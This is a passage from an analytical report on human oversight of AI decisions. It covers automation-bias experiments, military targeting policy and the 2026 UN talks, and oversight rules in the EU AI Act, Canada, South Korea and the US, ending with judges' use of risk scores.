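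Horowitz and Kahn tested how people use advice in a similar task. They surveyed roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative of all adults except in China and Russia, where they represented only urban adults.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomly varied whether the advice was right.

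They also measured each person's background in AI, combining knowledge, familiarity and practical experience. The table shows the estimated chance that someone would change their answer after advice from an AI.

| Measure of AI background | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
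| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little trust it too much, and those who know a lot are better at judging when to rely on it. If so, a short introductory course could lead an overseer to trust AI too much.

But these percentages include every switch, even from a wrong answer to a right one, and switching is automation bias only when the advice is wrong. The participants also found the task difficult, averaging only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, when guessing would give 2.5. Someone who is close to guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser. The estimates for the highest level of knowledge are less certain, because only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

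The evidence that AI background helps is stronger for people who did badly in practice. When their own answer and the advice disagreed, those with more AI background chose correctly more often, with accuracy rising from about 50% to nearly 70%.

Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the original sample who were of similar age and had attended university. They analysed the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

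This is encouraging, but it does not show that military training caused the difference. The cadets were volunteers from a selective academy, and they took the survey three years after the public did. They also knew more about AI and were much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public. Statistical adjustment may not remove every difference of this kind.

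Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials, about the same as the public's 45.1%, which they interpret as algorithm aversion. That figure is probably far too high. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, about 44% of them with AI advice, which makes roughly 520 trials. The analysis includes 516, so it seems to count rounds in which the AI merely agreed with a cadet who was already right and had no reason to switch.

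The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested. Giving more weight to a tested system would be sensible in the field, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Like the Patriot crew, the cadets depended on what others had told them about the system's reliability.

### American practice and the UN talks in 2026

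In May 2026, Kahn and colleagues still cited the 2023 directive as the American policy on human oversight of force. DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argued in *The End of the Loop* that the Defense Department should adopt meaningful human control.

AI has also enabled commanders to receive targets faster. In its war against Iran, the American military reportedly made extensive use of the Maven Smart System, which analyses images and other data to identify targets. Kahn and colleagues write that information which used to take hours or days to reach senior commanders now took minutes, and that this helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short period. A commander can still make every decision, but if targets arrive faster and the staff does not grow, there is less time to check each one.

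A 2023 political declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, calls for training that reduces the risk of automation bias. A UN expert group discussed a draft in May 2025 that would have states take measures to detect and correct this bias. These provisions are more specific about the overseer's competence than the phrase "meaningful human control", but they do not specify how well the overseer must perform.

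The expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) reported that on 4 September 2026 the group agreed on elements for a possible agreement about autonomous weapons but did not decide what legal form it would take. Before the treaty's review conference that November, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate binding rules. The organisation blamed earlier delays largely on states exploiting the consensus requirement.

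The conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without that mandate. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), governments gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity and pointed out that in a General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had called for negotiations. The general law of war still applies to autonomous weapons, but no treaty sets a specific standard of human control for them.

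## How the requirement spread through AI rules worldwide

Civilian rules on AI now commonly include human oversight, though lawmakers mean different things by it. The 41 policies in Green's collection fall into three groups. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, as Kenya's 2019 data protection law does. Fourteen emphasise that a person must keep the discretion to depart from the system's advice. One is a Canadian directive under which a person makes the final decision when the stakes are high. The other seven call for "meaningful" human input. For example, a 2020 Washington State law lets government agencies use face recognition in high-impact decisions only if those decisions get meaningful human review.

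None of these seven policies defines "meaningful" precisely. Green found that together they set much the same conditions as the 2018 European data protection guidelines, and also call for the reviewer to understand how the system works.

Green found the documents by searching for recent laws and bills on AI and privacy and following up academic work and news stories. He also gathered manuals, policies and court rulings on two controversial American uses of risk scores, in criminal justice and in child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. He kept only the 41 documents that discuss how people use or oversee algorithms, so the collection cannot show what proportion of AI laws require oversight.

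The collection also contains fewer independent decisions than documents. Eleven of the 20 laws on solely automated decisions are the GDPR, a parallel EU directive for law enforcement, and the laws that eight member states and Britain passed to implement the GDPR. Ten of the 14 documents about discretion concern the two American uses of risk scores. If Green had looked into other controversies, the groups would have had different sizes.

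### International principles

In April 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission published ethics guidelines for AI, with "human agency and oversight" as the first of seven requirements. *Human oversight of AI systems*, an article in the Polish legal newsletter *In Principle*, explains three arrangements that the guidelines describe. Suppose an employer uses AI to decide on pay rises. With a human in the loop, a manager takes an active part in each decision. With a human on the loop, the system awards the rises while a manager monitors it. With a human in command, managers decide whether and how to use the system, and may check only that its decisions overall stay within some limit on inequality.

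The guidelines count all of these as human oversight, even though managers who are only in command may never look at an individual case. Their role is much closer to institutional oversight. The expert group partly compensated for this by asking for more testing and stricter governance when people can exercise less oversight.

The group based the requirement on respect for human autonomy. According to In Principle, the underlying idea is that only people can understand the wider context in which an AI system operates, even where its abilities exceed theirs. This is an assumption about human competence. In Principle admits that people may be unable to oversee a machine that is more intelligent than they are, and presents the requirement as a choice to give people primacy despite such doubts. The EU later cited the guidelines in its AI Act, which made human oversight a legal requirement for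 high-risk systems.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its own AI principles in May 2019, and G20 leaders welcomed a version of them the following month. The original text recommended safeguards "such as capacity for human determination". The May 2024 revision, reproduced in AGORA's *OECD AI Principles (May 2024 update)* (2024), replaced "human determination" with "human agency and oversight". The revised principles also call for ways to override, repair or shut down a system that threatens undue harm. According to *Evolving with innovation*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, 47 jurisdictions have endorsed the principles. But "such as" makes human oversight an example of a safeguard, so endorsing the principles does not commit a government to requiring it in any particular case.

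UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, which 193 countries adopted in November 2021, is more specific about when a person must decide. People should make the final decision when its effects are hard to reverse, and as a rule they should not leave matters of life and death to AI. In other situations they may choose to hand over control because the system works better, as long as a person or organisation remains responsible. UNESCO's idea of human oversight includes oversight by the public as well as by individuals.

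The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Unlike the other international texts, the treaty binds the states that ratify it. It requires "adequate transparency and oversight" suited to the context and the risk, but lets each state decide what that means. The treaty's explanatory report suggests human review, before or after a decision, as one possible safeguard.

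### Canada's four levels

Canada's binding rules for its own agencies are slightly older than any of these principles. The government began drafting them in October 2017 and launched them in March 2019, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. Countries therefore did not simply agree on principles first and then turn them into law.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires an agency to assess a system's likely impact before using it and assign the system to one of four levels. Decisions at level I have brief and reversible effects, while those at level IV are often irreversible. At levels I and II, the system may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision, and the process must include specific points where people can intervene.

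The 2023 version of the directive also sets training requirements for each level. Level I requires no training, and level II requires only documentation about the system. At level III staff must complete courses, and at level IV the courses must recur and the agency must be able to verify that staff completed them. The directive does not require an agency to show, at any level, that its overseers can catch the system's errors.

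Unlike the GDPR's Article 22, the Canadian rules also cover systems that only assist the officer making the final decision, as the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains. An agency must still test a system for bias and tell people about it even if an employee confirms the results.

In November 2024, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that agencies record human overrides, complaints and unexpected effects, and use the records to fix problems. At levels III and IV, people would have to review the system's output for accuracy and appropriateness. Recording overrides would give the government more information about its overseers, which is a good start because review lowers the error rate only when most overrides are corrections. But the draft did not require agencies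 to find out which overrides were right. The government amended the directive in June 2025 and described the changes as improvements to transparency, accountability, testing and monitoring.

### Named supervisors in South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, applies to private businesses as well as public services and requires human supervision of "high-impact" AI. CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), defines this as AI that could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights in certain fields, including health care, nuclear power, transport, hiring, lending and the assessment of schoolchildren.

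A business that provides such AI must publish the names and contact details of the people who supervise it and keep records of its safety measures for five years, according to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, also a law firm's account, adds that the business must define when and how people can intervene, and must have ways to interrupt the system and undo its actions. Staff also need training on the system's limits and on when to refer a problem to someone else.

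Publishing a supervisor's name gives that person a reason to take care, an incentive most oversight rules leave out. But the named supervisor may be a manager who rarely sees individual outputs. The Act also exempts "users", meaning those who receive an AI product or service, so the duty may fall on the company that supplies a tool rather than the one whose employees act on its results.

The Korean government has promised a grace period of at least a year, during which it will investigate only exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights violations. The main sanction for a business that breaks the supervision rules is an order to correct the violation. No one will know for some time whether named supervisors catch more errors.

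### American agencies and states

The United States kept the requirement after a change of president. In April 2025, under President Trump, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for how federal agencies use AI, replaced the Biden administration's guidance with memorandum M-25-21. The new memorandum urged agencies to adopt AI faster but kept many of the existing safeguards. IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards* quotes Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, who called the memorandum "a refinement and iteration of what was already in place".

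The memorandum covers AI that could have significant effects on people. Mondaq's *Watch What the Federal Government Does, Not What It Says* lists the memorandum's minimum practices, which include testing the system before use, monitoring it afterwards, and providing human oversight in proportion to the risk. Agencies must also train and assess the people who operate the system or use its output. The assessment requirement goes further than Canada's proof of attendance, although a quiz about the software would presumably satisfy it. If an agency cannot reduce the risks enough, it must stop using the system. An agency can also waive the minimum practices, but it must publish the waiver and a justification.

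State legislatures have taken up the idea too. Spatola (2026) describes human review as the safeguard American policymakers increasingly choose by default, in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*. The paper lists Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana among the states building stronger rules for government AI. Montana's 2025 law requires a person "in an appropriate responsible position" to review certain decisions and recommendations. That wording identifies the reviewer by rank and does not specify what that person must know about the system.

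California is more demanding. Its privacy regulator adopted rules in 2025 that restrict how businesses automate significant decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. A business avoids these restrictions if a person is involved in the decision, but the rules count someone as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Businesses that already automate such decisions have until January 2027 to comply.

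### What the rules require

The table compares the principles and rules. The Canadian entry on training reflects the 2023 version of the directive.

| Rule | Date | Who must oversee | What they must be able to do | Competence or proof of effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU expert group's guidelines | 2019 | The organisation chooses | Take part in decisions, monitor the system, or control its use | More testing if people have less oversight |
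| OECD principles | 2019, revised 2024 | Whoever develops or runs the system | Override, repair or shut down a harmful system | None specified for overseers |
| UNESCO recommendation | 2021 | Individuals and the public | Make the final decision when the effects are hard to reverse | None specified for overseers |
| Council of Europe treaty | 2024 | Each state chooses | Each state chooses | None specified for overseers |
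| Canadian directive | 2019, amended 2025 | A person, at levels III and IV | Make the final decision | Training, with proof of completion at level IV |
| South Korean AI Basic Act | In force 2026 | Named people at the business | Supervise, intervene and interrupt | Training and records of safety measures |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | 2025 | Staff of federal agencies | Intervene, in proportion to the risk | Training and assessment of operators |
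| Montana law | 2025 | A person in a responsible position | Review certain decisions and recommendations | A suitable position |
| California rules | 2025, with duties from 2027 | A reviewer at the business | Interpret the output and change the decision | Knowledge of how to use the output |

Several of these rules call for competent overseers, but none requires an organisation to measure whether its overseers improve decisions. Some European guidance recommends doing so. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, defined meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions (EDPS, 2025). By that definition, even a diligent reviewer with full authority does not provide meaningful oversight if the decisions do not improve.

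A checklist from EDPS (2026) then recommended tracking how well oversight works, for example by measuring the error detection rate and the frequency of overrides. These two measures would not be enough, because a reviewer who rejected every output would score the maximum on both while also overturning every correct one. The checklist also recommends measuring how oversight affects the quality of decisions, which is more useful because it would count the errors reviewers introduce as well as those they correct.

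### Rules that permit full automation

Many rules allow fully automated decisions, especially when a mistake is easy to reverse. Canada's two lower levels are the clearest example. Green also found laws or bills in Bahrain, Brazil, Québec, Uganda and the United States that don't prohibit any solely automated decisions but give people certain protections when one is made. Among all the policies in the group that restricts solely automated decisions, one of the most common protections is the right to have a person reconsider the result, which twelve policies grant explicitly.

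The EU's Digital Services Act applies the same idea to online platforms. A platform may suspend a user's account automatically. But if the user complains, the platform must decide the complaint under the supervision of qualified staff and not by automated means alone, as Silicon Republic's *The importance of humans in the loop for AI cannot be overstated* explains.

Other laws require human review only for refusals. Since July 2026, Arizona has required health insurers to have a medical director review each denial of care made on medical grounds and exercise independent judgement. Insurers may still automate approvals. In 1992, the European Commission suggested a similar division for bank loans.

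### Why lawmakers choose human oversight

The requirement does not seem to have spread mainly because of evidence that oversight works. Green found that policies requiring oversight rarely cite research on how people use algorithms, and that those that do usually express doubts, particularly about people relying too much on the algorithms' advice.

A human oversight requirement seems to resolve an old conflict in public administration. A benefits office should treat similar people alike, which favours strict rules, but it should also respond to unusual circumstances, which requires discretion. Green argues that governments hope to get consistency from the algorithm and flexibility from the human decision-maker. In an individual case, however, they may have to choose between the two. If two applicants have the same score and a caseworker overrides it for only one, she may have information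 the software lacks, or she may be treating similar people differently. The requirement leaves this choice to the caseworker instead of the legislature.

Copying also explains part of the spread. Green noticed that policies in the same group use very similar wording, and pointed out that earlier privacy laws had also spread through copying. South Africa, for example, passed its restriction on solely automated decisions in 2013, after the EU published a draft of the GDPR. When countries borrow a rule, their agreement is weak evidence that it works, because they may not have tested it separately.

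It is less clear how far this applies to South Korea. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* says the Korean law follows the EU's AI Act and a similar law in Colorado, while *Korea's New AI Law*, from the Brussels think tank ECIPE, rejects the idea that it descends from the EU's. The Korean and EU laws both single out AI that could seriously affect people's safety or rights, but a country can borrow that structure and still write its own duties for overseers.

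Human oversight also gives governments an alternative to banning a controversial system. Washington State could allow face recognition because someone would review the important decisions. All ten American documents on risk scores in Green's collection stress that staff or judges can depart from the score. Allegheny County's human services department, for instance, wrote that its child-protection tool did not "dictate" decisions. Some protesters have carried signs reading "Families over Algorithms", and an agency can answer them by saying that a person still decides.

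Finally, the requirement leaves someone answerable. UNESCO says it should always be possible to assign responsibility to a person or an organisation, and South Korea requires businesses to publish a name. If a person reviews the output, accountability seems to remain intact, reasoning that Spatola calls "intuitive and politically reassuring". The requirement can appeal to lawmakers even if they doubt the reviewer will catch many errors, because someone harmed by a decision will at least know whom to ask about it.

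## Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act describes what an overseer must be able to do in more detail than most other laws. Its oversight duties cover high-risk AI, which includes AI for uses the Act lists, such as hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices and machinery. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) reports that the European Commission expected 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market to be high-risk.

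The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. If an employer buys software that ranks job applicants, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

Neither has to comply yet. The duties for the listed uses were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027, as National Law Review reported. For AI in regulated products, the duties will begin on 2 August 2028, according to the trade association Leaseurope. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14.

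### What the provider must make possible

*Article 14*, as reproduced by the European Commission, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse.

Oversight is meant particularly for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality, accuracy and cybersecurity. The overseer is therefore likely to face the errors that engineers and testers failed to remove, which may also be the hardest to notice.

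Oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting where it is used. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. For example, a provider of hiring software might make the program withhold a rejection until a recruiter has opened the application, and might also instruct employers to have a second recruiter check a sample of the rejections.

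The provider must supply the system in a way that enables the overseer, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or bring it safely to a halt, for instance with a stop button.

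Another rule covers remote biometric identification, such as searching a database for a face recorded on camera. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it.

Suppose each reviewer rejects half of the wrong matches and a tenth of the right ones. If they judge independently, a wrong match gets past both a quarter of the time, but together they reject 19% of the right matches. In the earlier formula, *d* rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and *f* from 0.1 to 0.19, so the ratio *d*/*f* falls from 5 to about 3.9. Adding the second reviewer makes sense if wrongly identifying someone does much more harm than missing a match. The benefit will be smaller if both reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, as they might when they look at the same blurred photograph.

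EU or national law can waive the requirement for a second reviewer as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. A false match can do the most damage in these areas, since it may lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

### What the deployer must add

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", though deployers may organise their own staff and resources for this as they choose. They must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and notify the authorities, which is a form of institutional oversight.

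The table compares both articles with the four assumptions behind oversight.

| Assumption about the overseer | What the provider must enable | What the deployer must ensure | What neither article specifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices an error | Understanding and monitoring the system, interpreting its output, awareness of automation bias | Competence and training | What share of errors the overseer should catch |
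| Knows a better answer | Correct interpretation of the output, which helps in part | Competence | Access to information that the system lacks |
| Has the power and time to act | Ways to override the output and stop the system | Authority and support | A minimum time per case or a maximum workload |
| Is disposed to act well | Awareness of automation bias, which helps in part | Nothing explicit | Incentives, conflicts of interest or prejudice |

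The articles best cover the overseer's power to act. Their coverage of time is less certain, because it depends on how courts and regulators interpret "support". They give the least attention to motives. A prejudiced overseer, like the one in the university admissions example, could have all the competence and authority that Article 26 requires.

### How automation bias entered the law

The Commission's 2019 expert guidelines already included human oversight. The clause on automation bias appeared in the Commission's draft of the Act on 21 April 2021 and remained in the final text. Laux and Ruschemeier found almost nothing in the legislative history to explain why lawmakers named this bias and no other. To their knowledge, no earlier provision of EU law had explicitly mentioned a cognitive bias.

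In an opinion, the European Parliament warned that people may come to trust AI more than their own judgement, and that it is not always feasible to have a person correct the system. It cited experiments in which having a person correct the system gave AI more autonomy than its designers intended and left people with fewer chances to practise their skills. The Parliament wanted safe design and appropriate training to "overcome" automation bias. The final Act requires only that overseers can remain aware of the bias, and its recitals no longer include the explanation.

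Lawmakers also discussed moving much of the responsibility for oversight from providers to deployers, but the final Article 14 did not reflect this. While the Act was still a proposal, an article in The Parliament Magazine argued that it should require tests of human oversight. It described the 2018 crash in the United States in which a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian. The car alerted its operator to take over only 0.2 seconds before the collision. Article 14 as adopted requires effective oversight but does not prescribe a test of it.

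### The case against a duty of awareness

Laux and Ruschemeier mainly criticise the Act for putting the explicit duty concerning automation bias on the provider, although the bias arises where the deployer's staff work. The provider controls the screen, the instructions and how the system presents its results. But psychologists also attribute automation bias to tiredness, workload, the difficulty of the task, the social environment and whether people have to answer for their decisions. The deployer controls most of these, including how many applications a recruiter has to review.

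The duty is also weak in itself. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will simply notify overseers that the bias exists. That may achieve little, since a similar warning did not protect the students in the flight simulation experiment. Some promising measures, such as giving reviewers fewer cases, may reduce the bias without making anyone more aware of it.

Providers could instead make overseers more suspicious, for example by adding expressions of doubt to the system's outputs. This might help providers show that they had complied, but overseers would probably reject more correct outputs as well as more wrong ones. Rejecting correct outputs would harm deployers and the people whose applications a recruiter wrongly rejected, rather than the provider.

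Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted this kind of error in order to keep decisions in human hands. On that view, wrongly overruling a machine is a smaller problem than wrongly following its output. That ranking would make sense if oversight were mainly meant to preserve human autonomy, but its stated purpose in Article 14 is to reduce risks, and a wrong override can harm someone as much as a wrong output.

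Under a stricter proposed interpretation of Article 14, measures to raise awareness should have to work, because the article requires effective oversight. Deployers should share this duty with providers, because they must provide competent and trained overseers. The word "effectively" supports this reading, but the qualification "as appropriate and proportionate" leaves providers room to argue for less. Courts are unlikely to settle the matter before the duties apply.

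Some systems may avoid the human oversight duty because a provider can decide for itself that a system for a listed use is not high-risk, if the system poses no significant risk and meets one of several conditions. One condition covers systems that are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. But a recruiter who has already graded an applicant may change the grade after seeing the system's score, and automation bias makes it hard to know whether her review was proper. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines, adding a person who cannot overturn the output would not take a system out of the high-risk category. This does not address reviewers who can overturn the output but defer to it uncritically.

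Complying with the AI Act does not guarantee compliance with the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that, under the SCHUFA ruling, a court could find that a credit score had effectively determined the outcome of a loan application even if the bank had trained its loan officers and warned them about automation bias.

### What the standards may settle

A defender of the Act can reply that a general law has to leave such details to others. The same article covers exam marking, border checks and medical devices, and a limit on cases per hour that suited one would make no sense for another. Laux and Ruschemeier partly agree, saying that fixed measures for every use could miss important features of the context and that the causes of automation bias in AI are still uncertain.

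According to the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, technical standards are supposed to define how to meet the Act's requirements in practice. A provider that follows a harmonised standard can benefit from a presumption that its system complies with the law. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists human oversight among the areas for which the Commission has requested such standards.

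Work on the standards is late. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European organisations writing them, decided to have a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. They aimed to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. In a December 2025 guide, the Spanish AI agency AESIA (2025) still expected one document to cover human oversight, logging and transparency. On 7 August 2026, the German standards body DIN published a draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), that covers only human oversight. It invited public comments until 7 October.

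The draft addresses several subjects that critics found missing. Its table of contents, which DIN has published, lists clauses on testing for automation bias, how quickly a person must react, overload, and what to do if real-time intervention is technically infeasible. It also lists clauses on the competence and independence of the people who review biometric matches. The two clauses on automation bias together take up less than a page.

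However, the standard may not correct the imbalance between providers and deployers. The stated main audience of BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* is organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, although it has a section on measures for deployers to carry out. Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to oblige both sides to keep up with research on how people work with AI. They want the standards to cover all relevant biases, because automation bias may be a minor problem in some workplaces. They also warn that industry interests can capture the writing of standards.

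### How to prove that oversight works

The human oversight documents that companies currently produce are often poor evidence of compliance. According to IAPP, teams tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that this shows they have met Article 26. Such a chart doesn't show whether the person it names as overseer would notice a wrong output.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two methods. In one, an auditor could use a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer has been told about overtrust and adequately trained, and whether there is a stop button. Checklists are cheap and familiar from other product safety rules, but an organisation could pass every item while its overseers missed most of the errors.

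The alternative is an experiment in which overseers monitor a system for a set period and researchers measure whether they detect problematic outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. Researchers could also compare different ways of organising the work. This measures effectiveness directly, but it takes money and expertise, and the results may not apply to another workplace. Organisations might also have to repeat the experiment when the software or the staff changes.

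Measuring how well overseers catch errors is expensive partly because it takes many cases. If an auditor finds that overseers caught 25 errors in a sample of 50, the true share they catch could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 64%. If the system errs in 1% of cases, someone would have to establish the right answer in about 5,000 cases to find those 50 errors. Planting errors would be quicker, but people miss a larger share of rare targets than common ones, as the students classifying blood cells did. A test full of planted errors would therefore probably overstate the share that overseers catch in ordinary work.

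Sometimes there is no agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring tool whose provider promises that the selection rate for any minority group will be at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. Ten women and ten men apply, and the tool selects three women and four men for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which breaks the promise, but selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. An overseer could reasonably attribute the gap to discrimination or to chance. The percentage alone would not settle the question under EU discrimination law, because courts have relied more on context than on statistics.

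This also makes the awareness duty hard to enforce after something goes wrong. One bad decision is not proof of automation bias, since the overseer might have made the same decision unaided. Laux and Ruschemeier think expert testimony about the working conditions is the most practical evidence. An expert could examine what the overseers had learned about automation bias, or check the time stamps on their decisions for signs of inattention. Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, which will help if the logs record when the overseer responded.

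Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. That would save money, but a checklist can also give a clear result that is wrong. A regulator might do better to reserve experiments for the systems that could cause the most harm, whatever their checklists show, and to supplement those experiments with reviews of real overrides. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because an organisation can always justify its choices in hindsight. Small businesses might also avoid useful AI because they could not tell what the law required.

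### An experiment with recruiters and bankers

The Commission's own researchers ran an experiment to test whether human oversight prevents discrimination, one of the risks to fundamental rights that Article 14 is meant to reduce. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany.

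The researchers first had 528 members of the public act as applicants. To measure how well the applicants worked, the researchers asked them to add up sets of four numbers for five minutes. To measure whether they repaid trust, the researchers lent each applicant 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and let them choose how much to return. The researchers then trained AI models to predict the results. The "generic" models used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score, while the "fair" models left out gender and nationality. The generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

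Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to. Of the professionals, 460 decided without AI, 474 received recommendations from a fair model, and 477 received them from a generic one. Their pay depended on how an applicant they chose had performed.

The conditions gave the professionals much of what Article 14 requires. They saw how each characteristic had affected the AI's grade, and they could ignore the recommendation. The researchers told the group with the generic AI that the system took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

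The professionals were nevertheless as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Without AI, they had tended to favour women. The fair AI eliminated this tendency, while the generic AI led them to discriminate against women and against Italian applicants. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality, and the professionals' own preferences influenced their choices about as much with either AI as without one.

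However, the AI had little influence. Even when it graded one applicant much higher than the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following its recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission team behind the project, likewise reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". Oversight thus failed in two ways, because the professionals rejected much of the useful advice and still let some of the discrimination affect their choices.

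The experiment compared people who had AI advice with people who did not. It had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it does not show that overseers made the generic AI's decisions worse. Since the professionals often departed from the recommendations, they may well have discriminated less than the generic AI would have alone. Adding numbers is also a poor substitute for a real job, and the professionals never met the applicants.

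In interviews afterwards, 13 of the participants discussed how they make decisions at work. They tended to put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. They also noted that they had received no feedback on whether their decisions or the AI's had been right, which training alone would not provide.

The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommended continuous monitoring of the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions. Deployers would need it because an overseer reviewing one application at a time cannot see a pattern of discrimination. In the paper's experiment, a recruiter who chose a man over a woman in one pair might have had a good reason, and the bias against women became visible only when the researchers analysed nearly 17,000 choices together.

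## Judges and risk scores in American courts

Judges are in a better position to oversee an algorithm than most of the people described so far. A judge who receives a risk score is free to disregard it, has long experience of weighing evidence, and usually knows things about the defendant that the score leaves out. Judges clearly do disregard scores, but it is harder to tell whether their decisions improve when they do.

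### What a risk score predicts

A pretrial score estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again before trial, and a judge may consult it when setting bail. A sentencing score estimates the likelihood of a new arrest or conviction in the following years. Neither score measures how much punishment someone deserves. They also don't measure crime directly, because arrests and convictions depend partly on whom the police stop and whom prosecutors charge.

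Most of these tools are simple. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, describe them as weighted checklists, in which each fact about a person adds points to a total. On Virginia's form for nonviolent offenders, being under 30 added 13 points, while having been to jail or prison five or more times as an adult added only 9. When the paper was written, courts in 28 states used such a tool at sentencing.

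In Virginia, a probation officer or prosecutor filled in a set of worksheets for the judge. The cover page showed the range of sentences that the state's guidelines recommended. Below it was a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", which the official ticked if the offender's score was low enough. To find the score itself, the judge had to look in the later pages. The score ranked offenders but came with no estimate of how many people with that score reoffend.

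Many judges did not know much about how the risk scores were produced. The Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the “black box”* (2018) cites a survey in which only 29% of Virginia judges called themselves "very familiar" with the tool they used, and 22% were unfamiliar or only slightly familiar with it.

### State v. Loomis

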